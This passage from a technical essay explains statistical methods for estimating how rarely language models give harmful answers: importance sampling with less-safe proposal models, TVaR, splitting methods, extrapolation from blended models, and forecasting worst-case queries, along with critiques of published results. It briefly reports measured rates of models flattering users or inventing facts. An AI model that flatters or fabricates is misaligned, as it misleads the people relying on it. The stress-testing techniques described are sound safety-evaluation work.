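Real proposals don't raise all harmful answers by the same factor, and small differences in token probabilities multiply over the length of an answer. If the original model gives every token of a 200-token answer a probability 5% higher than the proposal does, that answer's weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give an estimate with infinite variance.

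A type of harm that the proposal rarely produces is more dangerous than a large weight that shows up in the sample, because it usually goes unseen. Suppose the model gives a blatantly harmful answer with probability 0.00002 and a subtly harmful one with probability 0.00008. The proposal gives blatant answers half the time but subtle ones only once in 10,000. In 95% of samples of 500, no subtle answer appears, and the estimate is about 0.00002, five times too low. In nearly all the others, one subtle answer with a weight of 0.8 adds 0.8/500 = 0.0016, and the estimate is about sixteen times too high. The estimates average to the true probability of 0.0001, but hardly any of them are close to it.

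In the common case, the evaluator gets no warning, because the 250 blatant answers all have the same small weight and the calculated error is tiny. A usual check is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, which is low if a few weights dominate. For a credit portfolio, *Importance Sampling Enhanced with the COS Method for the Portfolio Risk Allocation* (2026) reports an effective size of about 400 for a method that had produced many more of the relevant losses. The check is useful when the large weights are in the sample, but it cannot detect a kind of harm that never appeared.

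Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that an accurate estimate needs roughly $e^D$ samples, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how badly the proposal matches the original model's distribution of harmful answers. For the ideal proposal, $e^D$ is 2, and for the one that undersamples subtle harms it is about 1,100. But 1,100 samples would have only a 10% chance of including a subtly harmful answer, so the rule gives an order of magnitude at best. The full theorem, which *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates for rare events, has an extra term for harmful outputs with unusually large weights. In this example, that term disappears only at about 58,000 samples. A companion result shows that an estimate from far too few samples will probably be too low.

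High estimates are more trustworthy than low ones. An unbiased estimate that can't be negative has at most a 5% chance of being twenty or more times the true value, since otherwise its average would be too high. So an estimate of 0.0001 supports the claim that the true probability is at least 0.000005, whatever the proposal was, but it gives no upper limit. To get one, the evaluator can draw a tenth of the outputs from the original model and calculate every weight against the mixture of the original model and the proposal. No weight can then exceed 10, but a harm that only the original model produces will appear no more often than in an ordinary sample one-tenth the size.

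### TVaR from the same samples

The weights fit directly into the minimisation form of TVaR:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{TVaR}}_\alpha = \min_\eta\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,(s_i-\eta)^+\right\}$$

For any fixed threshold $\eta$, the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the mean excess. The evaluator searches for $\eta$ within the scoring scale. Equivalently, the evaluator can start from the highest score and work down until the weights divided by $n$ add up to $1-\alpha$, then take the weighted average of those scores, as with traffic weights. *Assessing asset-liability risk with neural networks* (2021) uses weights this way to estimate VaR and expected shortfall for financial losses.

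For example, suppose 500 outputs from a proposal have these scores:

| Harm score | Outputs | Weight of each | Estimated probability in the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 0.0002 | 0.00006 |
| 0 | 250 | 2 | about 1 |

At $\alpha = 0.9999$, the tail has a probability of 0.0001. It includes all the harmful outputs, and the remaining 0.00002 is harmless outputs. TVaR is therefore (0.00002 × 1 + 0.00006 × 0.6)/0.0001 = 0.56. At $\alpha = 0.99995$ it is 0.76. A sample of 500 ordinary outputs would contain no harmful ones 96% of the time, and the plug-in estimate would then be 0 at every level.

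A proposal distribution that suits a harm rate may not suit TVaR. The best one for TVaR produces each output in proportion to its original probability times its excess over $\eta$, so it should favour the most severe outputs rather than any that count as harmful. In finance, *Efficient Black-Box Importance Sampling for VaR and CVaR Estimation* (Deo and Murthy, 2021) learns such a proposal from less rare losses. To estimate a pooled TVaR over many prompts, the evaluator should average the weighted excesses across prompts before minimising over $\eta$, because the whole pool shares one threshold.

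### Does it work on language models?

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the harm rate of single prompts. They tested it on five models with 1 to about 14 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4. For each model, they made a less safe version to sample from, called the proposal, and tuned how closely it followed the original. One way was to switch to the original model after the start of the answer. The remaining tokens then have the same probabilities under both, so the importance weight depends only on the opening. They chose the settings using a tenth of the 313 StrongREJECT questions, then used one proposal per model for all 313.

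The true probabilities were unknown, so they used the harm rate in 10,000 ordinary samples per question as a reference. They measured error as the average log-ratio between an estimate and this reference rate. They report that importance sampling matched the reference with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities around 0.0001 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

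The result is encouraging, but the comparison is weakest for the rarest harms. At a probability of 0.0001, the reference is based on only one harmful answer on average. Angell and colleagues excluded every question whose reference was zero, which left about 56 of the 313 questions for Olmo-3-7B and 85 for Phi-4. For harms with a probability of 0.0001, this exclusion removes 37% of cases and makes the reference for the rest about 1.6 times too high on average, so even a perfect estimate would look too low.

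The measured advantage over ordinary sampling also depends on how the comparison treats estimates of zero. Angell and colleagues replaced any estimate below $10^{-6}$ with $10^{-6}$, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. If the reference probability is 0.001, an ordinary sample of 500 answers contains no harmful ones 61% of the time, and each resulting zero counts as a thousandfold error. Raising the floor to $10^{-4}$ would reduce that to a tenfold error.

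In a separate, more convincing check, the researchers took the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk for each of 100 questions and drew 100 ordinary samples for each paraphrase. With Llama-3.1-8B, 61% of these paraphrases produced a harmful answer, compared with 11% of the original questions. High estimates therefore identify prompts that are risky under ordinary sampling.

No such check is possible for the lowest estimates. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was $5 \times 10^{-12}$. That estimate could be correct, but we would also expect one this low if the proposal's harmful answers were unlike those Phi-4 would occasionally write itself.

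The researchers also estimated how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flattered the user or invented facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each behavior. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, the rarer behavior.

The method needs access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it this way on closed models. It also depends on the judge, and one mistake can greatly distort the estimate. In the ideal example, a harmless answer has a weight of about 2, so a single false alarm among 500 outputs adds 0.004 to the estimate, forty times the true probability. Evaluators should read the flagged outputs with the largest weights before they report a result.

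If Angell and colleagues had kept the judge's five grades, the same samples and weights would have given them a TVaR for each question.

### Splitting promising answers

An evaluator can also sample only from the original model and spend more effort on answers that seem likely to become harmful. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many answers at once and pause them at fixed points. They use signals from inside the model to sort the partial answers into groups, then copy or drop answers until each group has about the same number. The answers in each group share that group's weight. For example, if 4 of 100 partial answers look risky, 50 copies of them continue with a weight of 0.04/50 = 0.0008 each, and 50 of the other answers continue with a weight of 0.96/50 = 0.0192 each.

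Poor grouping makes the estimate of a harm rate less precise but does not bias it. The same samples also stay valid if the evaluator changes the definition of harm, whereas a proposal built for one definition may fail for another. This would be useful for TVaR, which depends on the whole range of severe scores. The method helps little with harms that give no early sign. Liu and colleagues report that it is more efficient than ordinary sampling on several safety tasks.

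A related method, multilevel splitting, divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. If a tenth of cases pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on for four thresholds, the final probability is 0.0001. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used it to estimate how often random inputs make very small models produce a particular token, at probabilities from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-9}$. Their method often did better than the strongest competing method when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the competing method could score better because it tended to overestimate. For serious harms, the heavier penalty on underestimates is probably closer to what a developer wants.

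### The claim of 30 times fewer outputs

Pernice and Aranguri, of MIT and the company Goodfire, propose a shortcut in a forum post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (a rollout is one sampled output). The post has not been peer-reviewed and covers only one model, Qwen 3 4B.

One method blends the original model with a less safe version of it by taking a weighted average of the two models' raw token scores at each step. Harmful compliance becomes rarer as the original model's share of the blend rises. In the reported experiments, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell in roughly a straight line once the rate was below 50%. The method fits that line where compliance is common enough to observe, then extends it to a share of 100% to estimate the rate for the original model alone.

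For instance, if 40 of 100 outputs comply at a share of 60% and 4 of 100 comply at a share of 70%, the rate falls tenfold for every ten percentage points. Extending the line to 100% gives a rate of 0.4/10,000 = 0.00004. If 6 outputs had complied at the 70% share instead of 4, the estimate would be about 0.0002, five times as high. Real fits use more points, but they still extend the line well beyond the data.

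Pernice and Aranguri took prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, on which the model never complied in 100 outputs. They then tested how well each method separated the prompts on which the model complied at least once in 100,000 outputs from those on which it never did. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random prompt of the first kind above a random prompt of the second. Their method matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer outputs. That figure does not describe the accuracy of the probability estimates, because a method that overestimated every probability tenfold would have the same AUROC.

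Their method also beat importance sampling, but the comparison was weak because their version of importance sampling used the less safe model without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important. Importance sampling is also unbiased, while an error in the straight-line assumption would remain however many outputs the evaluator drew. Their method therefore seems better suited to finding prompts worth sampling more than to producing a figure to report.

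Methods that estimate only probabilities can still lead to TVaR if the evaluator applies them at several score thresholds, because

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(S-\eta)^+\right] = \int_\eta^{\infty} \Pr(S > s)\,ds$$

The StrongREJECT judge uses five evenly spaced grades, so when $\eta = 0$ the integral is a quarter of the sum of the probabilities of reaching each of the four grades above 0.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

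The methods so far estimate what a given prompt can produce. A deployed model also receives far more prompts than any test contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast how the highest risk among the prompts grows with the number of prompts.

They define a query's elicitation probability, $p_x$, as the chance that one sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p_x)$, and assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls in a straight line. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds, $\psi_n$, then satisfies

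$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

with a negative $a$. (The paper's version of the second formula has the wrong sign before $b$.) They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and convert the forecast back to a probability with $e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$. This is the case $\xi = 0$ of a generalised Pareto tail, on the scale of $\psi$.

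In practice, the number of orders of magnitude by which the highest probability lies below 1 shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. In this example the factor is 1.5, and the test has 1,000 queries:

| Queries | Highest probability expected | Orders of magnitude below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 4 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.002 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.017 | 1.8 |

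The main test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

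The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts usually erred on the safer side. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

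These tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. A computer can calculate this without sampling, but it excludes every other way to give the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew up to 500 outputs per query and counted any that contained a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest probability in the test would not change, but the forecasts reached at most 10,000 queries. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to get these probabilities with less computation, and Angell and colleagues later provided such a method.

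They also forecast two other quantities. One is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a threshold, for which the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude. The other is the chance of at least one harmful output when every query gets one response:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_{x_i})$$

This can be large even if no single query is risky. With 100,000 queries at a probability of 0.00001 each, it is 63%.

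All the forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Even when this assumption seems to hold, there is reason for caution, because Schwarzer and Niekum's similar extrapolation was too low for all eleven of their models.

None of these three quantities is a TVaR. The highest expected probability is a VaR over prompts at the level $1-1/n$. Like expected maximum toxicity, it rises with $n$, while TVaR at a fixed level does not. The chance of at least one harmful output also rises with $n$ and is close to 1 for almost any model given enough queries.

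An evaluator could calculate a TVaR from the fitted line by averaging the quantiles beyond a chosen level. In the example, the riskiest 1 in 1,000 queries each have a harm probability of at least 0.0001, but their average is about 0.0012 because a few are far riskier than the rest. This TVaR does not distinguish a mildly harmful answer from a catastrophic one, because it averages only the probabilities of harm. To include severity, the evaluator would have to replace each query's harm probability with its expected harm score, which importance sampling can also estimate.
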